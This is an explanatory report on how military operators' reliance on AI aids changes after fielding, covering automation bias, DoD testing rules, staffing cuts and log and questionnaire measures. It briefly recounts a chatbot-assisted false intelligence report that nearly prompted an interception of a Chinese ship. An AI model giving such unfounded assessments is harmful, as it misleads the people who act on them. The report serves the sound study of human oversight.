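# Measuring how operators rely on military AI over weeks and deployments

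## Why reliance has to be measured after fielding

Armed forces give many of their operators automated aids. Some mark vehicles in drone video; others label radar tracks or sort intelligence reports by urgency. Each mark, alert or recommendation from an aid is a *cue*, and the operator has to choose whether to act on it at once, check it first or disregard it. Operators may well choose differently after six months with an aid than in their first week.

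Most of what a force knows about how its operators rely on an AI aid comes from an *operational test*, a trial by representative users under realistic conditions. The test usually precedes full *fielding*, the issue of the system to units for real use. It may last only a few days, and its participants have just finished training on the aid. Testers have to use what these participants do to predict what other people will do months later, after a long run of cues that were nearly all correct.

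Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technology and has neglected how operators fit it into their work, which may change how well the two perform together. Academic research has a similar gap. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place within a single session. Such experiments cannot show whether an effect lasts.

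### Trust, reliance and their failures

*Trust* is an operator's belief that she can depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. *Reliance* is using the system's output in place of her own checking, or checking less because of it. An analyst expresses trust when she tells her sergeant that the new aid is excellent. If the aid marks a truck as a missile launcher and she forwards that identification without zooming in, she is relying on the aid, whatever she thinks of it.

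The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on. In their account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, and Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The reverse also seems likely in a busy operations room, where an analyst who doubts an aid may go along with it because forty more clips are waiting. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

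*Calibrated reliance* is reliance that is high where the system performs well and low where it performs badly. Suppose an aid recognises trucks on open roads by day but does poorly with vehicles under trees in thermal imagery. A calibrated analyst accepts the road cues after a glance and examines the ones under trees closely. A colleague who checks every second cue, whatever the scene, may do as much checking in total without being calibrated. Lee and See use two terms for what the colleague lacks. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and *functional specificity* is how far that trust attaches to particular functions of the system rather than to the system as a whole.

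*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. A radar operator is complacent if, after two quiet weeks, he stops comparing the aid's track labels with his other sources even though several labels a week are wrong. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes an older, more psychological definition from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American incident-reporting scheme, which describes complacency as self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance. The behavioural definition is more useful for measurement because logs don't record self-satisfaction.

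*Automation bias* covers two errors: following wrong advice from a system, and missing something because the system did not flag it. An analyst makes the first error when she reports a fuel lorry as a launcher because the aid marked it as one, and the second when she scrolls past a real launcher that the aid left unmarked. A possible real case dates from the spring of 2026, when American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship over a false report that it carried parts for nuclear weapons, according to anonymous sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The analyst behind the report had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence on the cargo, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). The case counts as automation bias only if the analyst accepted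 a wrong answer from the chatbot rather than misreading a sound one.

A *first failure* is the first error by the aid that a given operator encounters after a run of correct performance. For example, an analyst might get six weeks of correct cues and then one that marks a school bus as a troop carrier. Her reaction to a first failure can be observed only once, because by the next wrong cue she already knows that the aid can fail.

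### An invented aid for drone video

The following case is invented. No such aid or unit exists, and the numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy.

A force deploys an aid that cues analysts of drone video. Sixty operators use the aid, in 12 crews of five. Each operator receives 50 cues per working day, and one cue in 1,000 is wrong.

The whole force then handles 3,000 cues a day, of which about three are wrong. A single operator gets a wrong cue about once every 20 working days. The commander therefore has to deal with errors every day, even though the aid almost always works for any one operator.

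A five-day trial gives each operator 250 cues. If the errors fall at random, the chance that all 250 are right is 0.999 raised to the power 250, or about 78 per cent. Even if all 60 operators took part, around 47 of them would go home without having seen the aid make a mistake. If the testers could get only one crew of five, which is perhaps more realistic, there would be a 29 per cent chance that the entire trial contained no wrong cue. Any operator who did meet one would meet it within a week of starting, when she was probably still checking nearly everything. (Real errors tend to bunch together, in bad weather for instance, so the random pattern is a simplification.)

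### Why a good aid reduces checking

If a proper check of one cue takes 20 seconds and one cue in 1,000 is wrong, an analyst who checks every cue spends an average of 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, for each error she catches. If she has a queue of unwatched footage, she will notice that checking catches few errors for the time it takes, and for some errors she will be right to check less.

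The point at which she stops being right can be written down. Let *p* be the chance that a cue is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

With *p* at 0.001 and a check that never misses, the loss from an error (*L*) has to outweigh the time spent on a thousand checks (1,000*c*), or five and a half hours of an analyst's time, for checking to be worthwhile. A mislabelled clip in an archive probably falls short of that, while a strike on the wrong vehicle clearly exceeds it. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the stakes as well as the error rate, and a drop in checking is not necessarily complacency. But the analyst spends time on checks fifty times a day and may never encounter the loss, so her experience pushes her towards less checking whether or not the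 stakes justify it.

She is also learning from the aid's record. A run of correct cues is real evidence that the aid works, but weaker evidence than it feels. An aid that errs on average once in 300 cues has a 43 per cent chance of getting through 250 without a mistake, so an operator who sees no errors in the first week cannot tell it from one that errs once in 1,000. A good record in the dry season also doesn't show how well the aid will work in the wet season.

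Attention changes as well. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system's automation increases and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over when needed. One cause Endsley lists is the shift from actively processing a situation to passively watching it. If that is right, an analyst's checks may get worse as well as rarer, so that *d* falls along with the number of checks. *Open Questions* raises a related worry about skill. The few studies that follow people over repeated use measure whether they rely on the AI appropriately, but do not establish whether they can still reason without it.

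Some evidence of this drift comes from outside the laboratory. One of the field studies that *Open Questions* cites, by Kahr and colleagues, found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Larger numbers come from software work. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an analysis of logs from Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed around 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

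That change is large and in the direction the argument predicts, but it is weak evidence about soldiers. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, whereas a drone analyst usually cannot stop using hers. The product was also improving over that time, so some of the extra freedom users gave the agent may have been justified. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they had not simply stopped paying attention, although The Decoder considers the increase modest. Moving from approving every step to intervening at suspicious ones could be calibrated reliance, but confirming that would require knowing which of the agent's steps were wrong and whether users interrupted those steps.

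Operators also don't reliably start checking again after the aid makes an error. In one experiment that Gawron reviews, a third of the pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Operators can also miss errors for reasons other than trust. Gawron reports an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which pilots most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them, a category separate from over-reliance on automation.

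### Harm from too much reliance and from too little

Operators can do harm by relying on automation too much or too little, so the remedy is not simply for them to trust their aids less. Lee and See call these two failures *misuse* (relying on automation where it is inappropriate) and *disuse* (rejecting automation that works). In one of their examples of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their benefit.

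In the drone unit, misuse means that one wrong cue a month gets past an analyst and into a targeting folder. Disuse means that an analyst ignores the aid's cues and searches all the footage herself. She works more slowly than the other analysts and probably misses vehicles that the aid found, and the force has paid for a system she doesn't use. Nobody is likely to file an incident report about this.

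This two-sidedness makes reliance hard to measure. The most obvious statistic, the share of cues that operators accept, is nearly useless for an aid this good. In a month of 1,000 cues with one wrong, a perfect analyst accepts 999 and an analyst who has stopped looking accepts all 1,000. Their totals differ by a single cue, and judging whether an analyst rejected the right one requires knowing which cue was wrong.

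### What a trial hides

Ordinary trials have another defect that more days or crews would not fix. Testers want data on the system, so they tell participants to use it. That makes sense for measuring how well people perform with the aid, but it prevents testers from seeing whether operators would have chosen to use it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office makes this point in its 2024 guidance on testing AI-enabled systems together with the people who use them, which is among the testing resources on ai.mil.

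In the invented unit, all 60 analysts would work with the aid every day of the trial. Six months later, 10 of them might switch it off on most shifts, and another 20 might forward its cues without reading them. The trial results would be the same whether or not this happened.

Testers could make use of the aid optional during the trial, but that would only show how newly trained people choose in their first week, with observers in the room. To learn how the same people choose after 6,000 cues, about six of them wrong, someone has to measure them at that point. In this example, reaching 6,000 cues takes about 120 working days, and very few forces will hold a unit in a test for that long. The operators will be in the field by then, so their reliance has to be measured there.

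### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how reliance develops, but none is quite right. Laboratory experiments give the clearest view of a first failure because researchers control when the aid fails, but they usually last only hours and use volunteers who have nothing at stake. Interaction logs, the time-stamped records of what an aid showed and what the operator did, can follow real work for months, and short questionnaires can add what the operators believed at the time, but neither reveals whether a given cue was correct. Studies and incident reports from fielded military systems cover the right people and the right stakes, but they over-represent the days when something went badly wrong. Naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers record people using partly automated cars in everyday traffic, come closest to a continuous record of how habits form, but driving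 is a very different task. In airport screening, unlike in interaction logs, the right answer is known for some cases, because the equipment inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. The employer can therefore measure detection during normal work. A military unit could in principle do the same with deliberately wrong cues, but its commanders would have to be willing to plant errors in a system that people use to decide whom to shoot at.

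## What official guidance asks for after fielding

Some of the US Department of Defense's rules for testing AI systems still apply after a unit receives the system. The rules cover the system in great detail but the people who use it in much less. The best official advice on measuring operators over time is in a separate document that has less authority.

### The testing manual

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, this testing "must extend into operations and sustainment", meaning the years when units use and maintain the system.

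Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside its expected range of performance. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react well enough to prevent a bad outcome. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, meaning how well the operator and the system work together.

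A short trial of the invented drone aid would contain few or no natural errors for analysts to recognise. The manual also requires a plan for simulating infrequent and dangerous conditions, so testers could stage twenty wrong cues in a simulator. That would show how analysts react in their first week with the aid, but the manual does not require anyone to repeat the exercise in month six.

The manual requires testers to assess "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This measure could mislead, because an analyst who forwards every cue without reading it has a lot of confidence in the system. Her confidence is informative only when compared with the aid's accuracy on the same kind of cue, and the manual doesn't call for that comparison.

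### What sets off a new test

After a system is fielded, the manual relies on triggers for new testing and reporting. The programme manager, the official responsible for delivering the system, must write down the criteria for these triggers. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes to the design or the environment. It must also list the measures that testers will need to repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift quickly.

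The list covers changes in the system and its surroundings but omits changes in the operators, which could do as much damage.

Suppose the programme manager for the drone aid decides to retest if the error rate doubles or if the unit moves to a new theatre. Six months later the unit is in the same place and the aid is as accurate as ever, so neither condition has triggered a retest. Meanwhile the share of cues that analysts properly check has fallen from 80 per cent to 15 per cent. The force still gets about three wrong cues a day. If a check always reveals an error, and analysts check wrong cues no more often than right ones, the number of errors they miss has risen from 0.6 to 2.55 a day, or from 12 to 51 over a month of 20 working days.

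The manual does not prevent the programme manager from adding a criterion about checking, but he would have to think of it himself. He would also have to choose the figure, because the manual sets no number of operators, interval between measurements or threshold for reliance.

The manual is far more specific about data. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset. Testers must keep one of them from the developers, and it must not share any items with the other three. The manual gives two example criteria for judging whether a test was adequate, and both concern how well the test data cover the conditions that matter. Neither addresses whether enough operators took part or whether they had used the aid long enough to get used to it.

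No single figure would suit every programme, since an aid for drone video may give an analyst 50 cues a day while a missile-warning aid gives one a month. That is a reasonable defence of leaving the numbers out, but the department could still require each programme to state and justify its own figure. The manual already takes a similar approach to data, where planning documents should define how the independent test dataset will grow over time.

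### Systems the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or generative AI, but says it will be updated once test procedures for these have matured. That update has not appeared on *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer secondary name). The list includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026 but still shows 5000.101 with its original date and no amendment.

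The exclusion now leaves out some of the most consequential systems in use, though it may have looked like sensible caution in December 2024. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship would also fall outside the manual. General rules on operational testing presumably still cover such systems, but the provision about users recognising unexpected behaviour does not.

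Policy on generative models is also moving in the other direction. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed, but they argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate the models it now adopts so quickly. They expect operators to defer too much to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, and to learn to distrust and bypass models whose failures nobody has mapped.

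The 30-day rule also makes long-term measurement harder. If a new model arrives every few months, an analyst with half a year's experience has used each of several models for only a few weeks or months. Her habits carry over from one model to the next, but the models may make different errors, so a habit that was justified with one model may not be with another.

### The AI office's advice

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's guidance on human systems integration, issued in April 2024, comes much closer to what a study of reliance would need. It recommends a test strategy for after fielding and advises testers to measure both new and experienced operators. It also recommends re-evaluating users' mental models, their understanding of what the system does and where it goes wrong. It suggests free play, in which operators use the system as they like for long enough that new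 uses can appear.

Each of these would catch something that the manual's triggers miss. Comparing new analysts with experienced ones would show the fall in checking from 80 to 15 per cent, even if the aid had not changed. A gap between the groups could also have another cause, such as the most careful analysts having been promoted out of the unit, so it is only a reason to look further. Asking about mental models could reveal that analysts who saw only correct cues on open roads now believe the aid works equally well under trees. Free play matters because people find uses that nobody tested. For example, an analyst might start treating an unmarked clip as proof that the clip is empty, and skip it.

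The office also advises testers to combine several kinds of measure.

All this guidance is advisory, because the manual sets procedures that programmes must follow but gives the AI office the job of issuing guidance, methods and best practice for testing. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, similarly distinguish instructions and manuals, which set out what the department requires, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it. A programme manager who is short of time can therefore meet the binding requirement with a general paragraph on human-machine teaming and ignore the more useful advice.

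### The developmental guidebooks

Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing, the engineering tests done while a system is being built. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test. Calibrated trust is a better target than the manual's "confidence". A companion guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) calls for iterative evaluation, which repeats testing as the system changes.

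The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, explains that developmental testers check a design against its technical specifications and the contract, whereas operational testers look at tactics and how a force will use the system. A developer can learn from early users that an interface encourages blind acceptance, and fix it, but someone else has to find out what a unit does after 6,000 cues.

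The need for such work was recognized by 2023. That year, the National Academies identified shortcomings including too little emphasis on human-AI teaming and the lack of a trained workforce for testing AI. In October, Alexander (2023), then the chief AI officer of the Pentagon's operational test office, warned in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that forces might field AI before anyone had defined adequate testing.

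In December 2025 GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that the department and the armed services revise their test policies to require iterative testing and continuing input from end users. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed in part with five and rejected one. It had not addressed any of them by August 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts to the test office (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Even if the department adopted the recommendations, input from users would mostly show how much they trust the AI rather than how much they rely on it.

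### Fewer people to do the testing

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation wrote the manual and approves exceptions to it for programmes on its oversight list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) puts the number back up at 45 by January 2026. (GAO's breakdown accounts for only 89 posts before the cuts, so the 126 presumably includes some that the breakdown leaves out.)

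The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged with others, so lack of staff does not explain every removal. The remaining officers told GAO that they now had more programmes each, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

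Oversight is most limited in the "middle tier of acquisition", a pathway that skips some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. As of February 2026 the test office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on this pathway, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The manual applies to AI systems on every pathway, but a programme that is not on the oversight list can have a weak monitoring plan that the test office never reviews.

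Following operators for months would be especially hard for an office in this state, because it takes staff who stay with one system and somewhere to keep the records. When the department stopped work on a support contract, it disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and GAO has since asked whether the department needs its own data repository. Outsiders also cannot easily check what is being done. In its letter, the Office of Senator Warren complains that by the end of July 2026 the department had taken all of the test office's unclassified annual reports off its website.

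The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is also short-staffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

### The case for speed

Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the test office that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. Breaking Defense reports that he estimated the cuts would save $300 million a year. The AI office has also lost some independence, since it used to report to the deputy secretary and is now under the research and engineering office. Its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets it deliver AI much more quickly.

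The argument for speed is serious. If the drone aid finds launchers that analysts would otherwise miss, each month of testing is a month in which those launchers are missed. For reliance, a shorter trial before fielding would probably be a good trade for proper measurement afterwards. So far the department has sped up fielding without requiring anyone to measure how operators' checking changes, and it has cut the office best placed to insist on that measurement.

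### A test of people and AI together

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were seeking bids for a project that could supply part of what is missing. MYSTIC DEPOT would be an "evaluation harness", common software for running the same tests on any vendor's AI and scoring the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, both organizations also want experts to be able to compare workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

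That comparison can reveal over-reliance that an accuracy score would not. Suppose analysts alone find 80 of 100 launchers in test clips, and the aid alone finds 90. If the two miss launchers independently, both will miss only two, so analysts who use the aid and still search as carefully as before could find up to 98. If analysts using the aid find only 90, they are adding nothing to what the aid finds alone, quite possibly because they no longer look at what it leaves unmarked.

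If the comparison were run only once, with newly trained analysts, it would have the same weakness as any other trial. Repeating it with the same analysts six months later, using new clips, would show whether their reliance on the AI had changed. DefenseScoop describes the solicitation's continuous monitoring as a way to take in and evaluate new models automatically. Whoever runs the tests would decide whether to bring the analysts back.

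## Interaction logs and trust questionnaires

A force that brings its analysts back after six months can study them with little effort by reading their interaction logs or giving them a questionnaire about trust. Logs measure reliance better, but only if someone has decided in advance what to record in them.

### What a log has to record

In the invented drone unit, a useful log entry might record the following events. At 14:02:10 the software shows an analyst a still frame from a clip, and she answers "no launcher". The aid then marks a launcher. She opens the full footage, watches it for 18 seconds and accepts the mark at 14:02:41. Nine days later another source shows that the vehicle was a fuel lorry, and a clerk adds this to the entry.

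If the software had not asked the analyst for her own judgement before showing the AI's advice, nobody could tell whether the advice changed her mind. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason for recording a person's judgement first. An analyst who accepts a correct cue may have weighed it well, or she may have already thought the same thing. In this case, the analyst probably checked, given the 18 seconds of viewing, but the late correction shows that she should have said no.

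The log also has to include clips that the aid left unmarked, because otherwise researchers can't tell when an analyst scrolls past every launcher the aid missed. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, separates agreeing with an alert from agreeing with the absence of one. False alarms make operators less likely to agree with alerts, while missed targets make them less likely to trust the absence of an alert.

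Logs are more useful if they also record whether the operator switched on the automation unprompted or after a prompt. In a US Army study of pilots, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found that unprompted use was more strongly linked than prompted use to how long the automation stayed on. If a new model may arrive every few months, each log entry also needs the model's version number.

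### The measures

Four common measures need no knowledge of the truth:

- Agreement rate = cues the operator accepted ÷ all cues
- Override rate = cues the operator rejected ÷ all cues
- Checking rate = cues on which the operator opened the evidence before responding ÷ all cues
- Switch fraction = cases in which the operator changed to the aid's answer ÷ cases in which her first judgement differed from it

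The agreement and switch formulas follow He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*. Two further measures, from Schemmer and colleagues, do need the truth:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the operator was wrong at first, the aid was right and she switched ÷ all cases in which she was wrong at first and the aid was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the operator was right at first, the aid was wrong and she kept her answer ÷ all cases in which she was right at first and the aid was wrong

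Both run from 0 to 1, and an operator with perfect judgement would score 1 on each. Both leave out every case in which the operator and the aid agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the AI or on her own opinion (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*).

These measures come from the laboratory. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 asked participants for a first judgement before showing them the advice, and 20 used novices. A busy unit probably couldn't ask operators for a first judgement on every clip, but it could ask for one on a random sample.

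### Two analysts who accept 95 per cent of cues

In an invented example, two operators, Ines and Tom, each handle 1,000 cues in a month of bad weather, when the aid is wrong on 50 of them. Its usual rate of one error in 1,000 would leave too few errors to compare the operators. They judge a still frame before each cue appears. Their first judgements are equally good, and each disagrees with 100 of the 950 correct cues and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. They accept every cue they already agree with, which leaves each of them with 140 disagreements.

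Ines opens the full footage for all 140 cues. She keeps her own answer on 38 of the 40 wrong cues and accepts 88 of the 100 correct ones. Tom never opens the footage. He keeps his own answer 50 times, more or less at random, on 14 of the wrong cues and 36 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Switch fraction | 64% | 64% |
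| Checking rate | 14% | 0% |
| RAIR | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| RSR | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Wrong cues accepted | 12 | 36 |
| Correct cues rejected | 12 | 36 |

The two analysts have the same agreement, override and switching rates. Their checking rates differ, and this can be seen the same evening, without anyone knowing which cues were wrong. But the checking rate can easily mislead, because footage can play while the analyst looks at something else. Driving researchers record where people look for this reason. RAIR and RSR are less easily distorted, but they can't be calculated until it is known which cues were wrong.

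RAIR and RSR should be interpreted together. If someone switches to the aid's answer with the same probability *s* whether the aid is right or wrong, their RAIR is *s* and their RSR is 1 − *s*, so the two add up to 1. The excess over 1 measures how well a person tells good advice from bad. Tom's scores add up to 0.99, and Ines's to 1.83.

Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from an AI that was right on half the reviews they saw. Without explanations, participants had an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, which sum to about 1. They switched to the AI's answer about 30 per cent of the time when it was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong. The high RSR therefore mostly reflects a reluctance to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the switching rates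 were 39 and 31 per cent, a modest improvement.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally separate reliance, which they define as the probability of following the AI, from the ability to tell situations apart. They then calculate how much worse people perform than a rational decision-maker because of errors in each.

A rough version of this can be applied to Tom if every error counts the same. He makes 72 errors. Since he doesn't check, accepting every cue would have reduced that to 50, so 22 errors come from following the aid too rarely. Someone who judged all 140 disagreements correctly would have made ten errors, so another 40 come from not telling good cues from bad. A commander who saw only Tom's checking rate would tell him to trust the aid less, which would make his results worse unless he also started checking.

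A combined score can hide whether people are getting better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference well within what chance could produce.

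### What goes wrong over months

Ines and Tom each accepted ten wrong cues in cases where their own first judgment was also wrong. RAIR and RSR ignore these cases, which is reasonable in an hour-long experiment but could be a serious flaw over six months.

Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with help from an AI, which in one condition had learned from data with too many cases of dengue fever. They noticed that repeated contact with the AI could shift the estimates people gave before seeing its advice. If analysts pick up their aid's biases in the same way, their first judgements are no longer independent of the aid. Suppose that after six months Ines initially disagrees with only 20 of the 50 wrong cues and sticks to her answer on 19 of them. Her RSR is still 0.95, but she now accepts 31 wrong cues instead of 12. A unit that relies on RSR therefore also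 has to track how often first judgements are right.

Late or missing truth causes a different distortion. A force is more likely to learn the truth about a cue if it acted on it, because somebody sent another sensor or a patrol. In the extreme case, the unit learns the truth only about cues the analyst accepted. She then accepted every cue known to be wrong, which makes her RSR 0, and every cue known to be correct, which makes her RAIR 1. Ines and Tom would both get these scores. The remedy is to establish the truth for a random sample of cues, including rejected ones and unmarked clips. This takes analysts' time, and for some clips nobody will ever know what the vehicle was.

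The shortage of errors is another problem. If one cue in 1,000 is wrong, the 60 operators together see about 60 wrong cues a month. If their first judgements are right on 80 per cent of those, 48 cases count towards RSR, fewer than one per operator. That is enough for a rough figure for the unit but not for an individual. Every cue counts towards the checking rate, so it is the most practical measure for following one person from month to month.

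### Logs of AI assistants

Software companies have far larger logs than any of these experiments. In Anthropic's Claude Code logs, experienced users used full automatic approval (a kind of agreement rate) about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted Claude more often (a kind of override). Nobody can calculate anything like RSR from these figures without a record of which steps were wrong.

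Average reliance can rise because cautious users leave, even if nobody's habits change. If 20 of 100 new users always give automatic approval and 80 never do, and 50 of the cautious users then give up on the product, the share who always approve doubles to 40 per cent. Departures are unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's result, but comparing new users with old ones cannot rule this out. Military units lose people to postings, with the same effect on the averages. A *reliance trajectory* is the course of one operator's reliance over weeks or months, so the log has to identify the same person throughout, and the analysis has to compare that person's later behaviour with their earlier behaviour.

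### The questionnaires

American defence testers have their own trust questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), until recently researchers could learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system, so the defence community wanted a validated way to measure it directly.

TOAST has nine items. Respondents rate how well they understand the system on four of them and how well it performs on the other five. The split is useful because an analyst who rates the system's performance high but her own understanding low may rely on it too much.

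Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated TOAST in 2020 on separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both samples, the answers fell into the two expected groups, and scores on each group predicted scores on related concepts. This is good evidence that TOAST measures a coherent attitude, but not that a high scorer will accept a wrong cue.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the older and better-known questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 items on a seven-point scale, some about trust and some about distrust. They regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, but later analyses found that the answers fell into two correlated groups. Researchers who add all the items into one score could therefore miss a month in which analysts came to trust the aid more in some respects and distrust it more in others. Researchers used the questionnaire for two decades before anyone did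 much to validate it.

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues) tested whether the Jian scale itself biases people's answers. A constant upward bias would matter less in a long study than in a single trial, because it would cancel out when a unit compares March with September. Changing the questions during the study would do more damage. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undo a scale's validation by altering its components. A year-long study therefore has to keep the same wording from start to finish.

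How repeated use affects the answers is less clear. Ranes and colleagues gave pilots the Jian scale four times in one session. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people rate their trust after each of 30 problems and found that reporting it did not affect their reliance. That supports asking often within one sitting, but an analyst who fills in the same nine items every Friday for six months may start copying last week's answers, and a "5" may mean something different to her once she has seen the aid fail. Validation on separate groups of people can't detect either problem.

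### How closely trust and reliance go together

Differences between people in stated trust are only weakly related to differences in their behaviour. Patton collected studies that had measured both trust, by questionnaire, and *dependence*, her term for what people did with the automation. The average correlation was 0.15, so stated trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Individual results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. Stated trust was more closely related to where people looked. Those who trusted the automation more monitored it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also found that the correlation across people was quite low.

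The Army study found a similar result in a more relevant group. Seventeen active-duty aviators, averaging nearly 2,200 flight hours, flew four simulated trials of about five minutes each, while software logged when they used automation for any of four tasks. The kind of task and their workload predicted how much they used it, but neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust after each trial did. With 17 people, a correlation between individuals has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed one of 0.15 or even 0.3. The aviators also used the automation equally often whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, perhaps because five minutes was too short for them to notice the difference.

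People can report similar trust in two designs but behave differently when using them. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people with some knowledge of AI judged 20 alerts about attacks on drone networks, six of them wrong. Participants who could question a chatbot about the alerts reported almost the same trust as those with a dashboard (4.23 against 4.20), but their RSR was 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the dashboard group. A tester using only the questionnaire would have missed this difference, although the RSR scores are rough because each person saw only six wrong alerts.

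Some recent results suggest that questionnaires can track reliance much more closely. Srinivasan and Thomason tested laypeople on science questions and doctors on diagnoses, and report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between stated trust and switching to the AI's answer on the next problem. The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent when it was higher.

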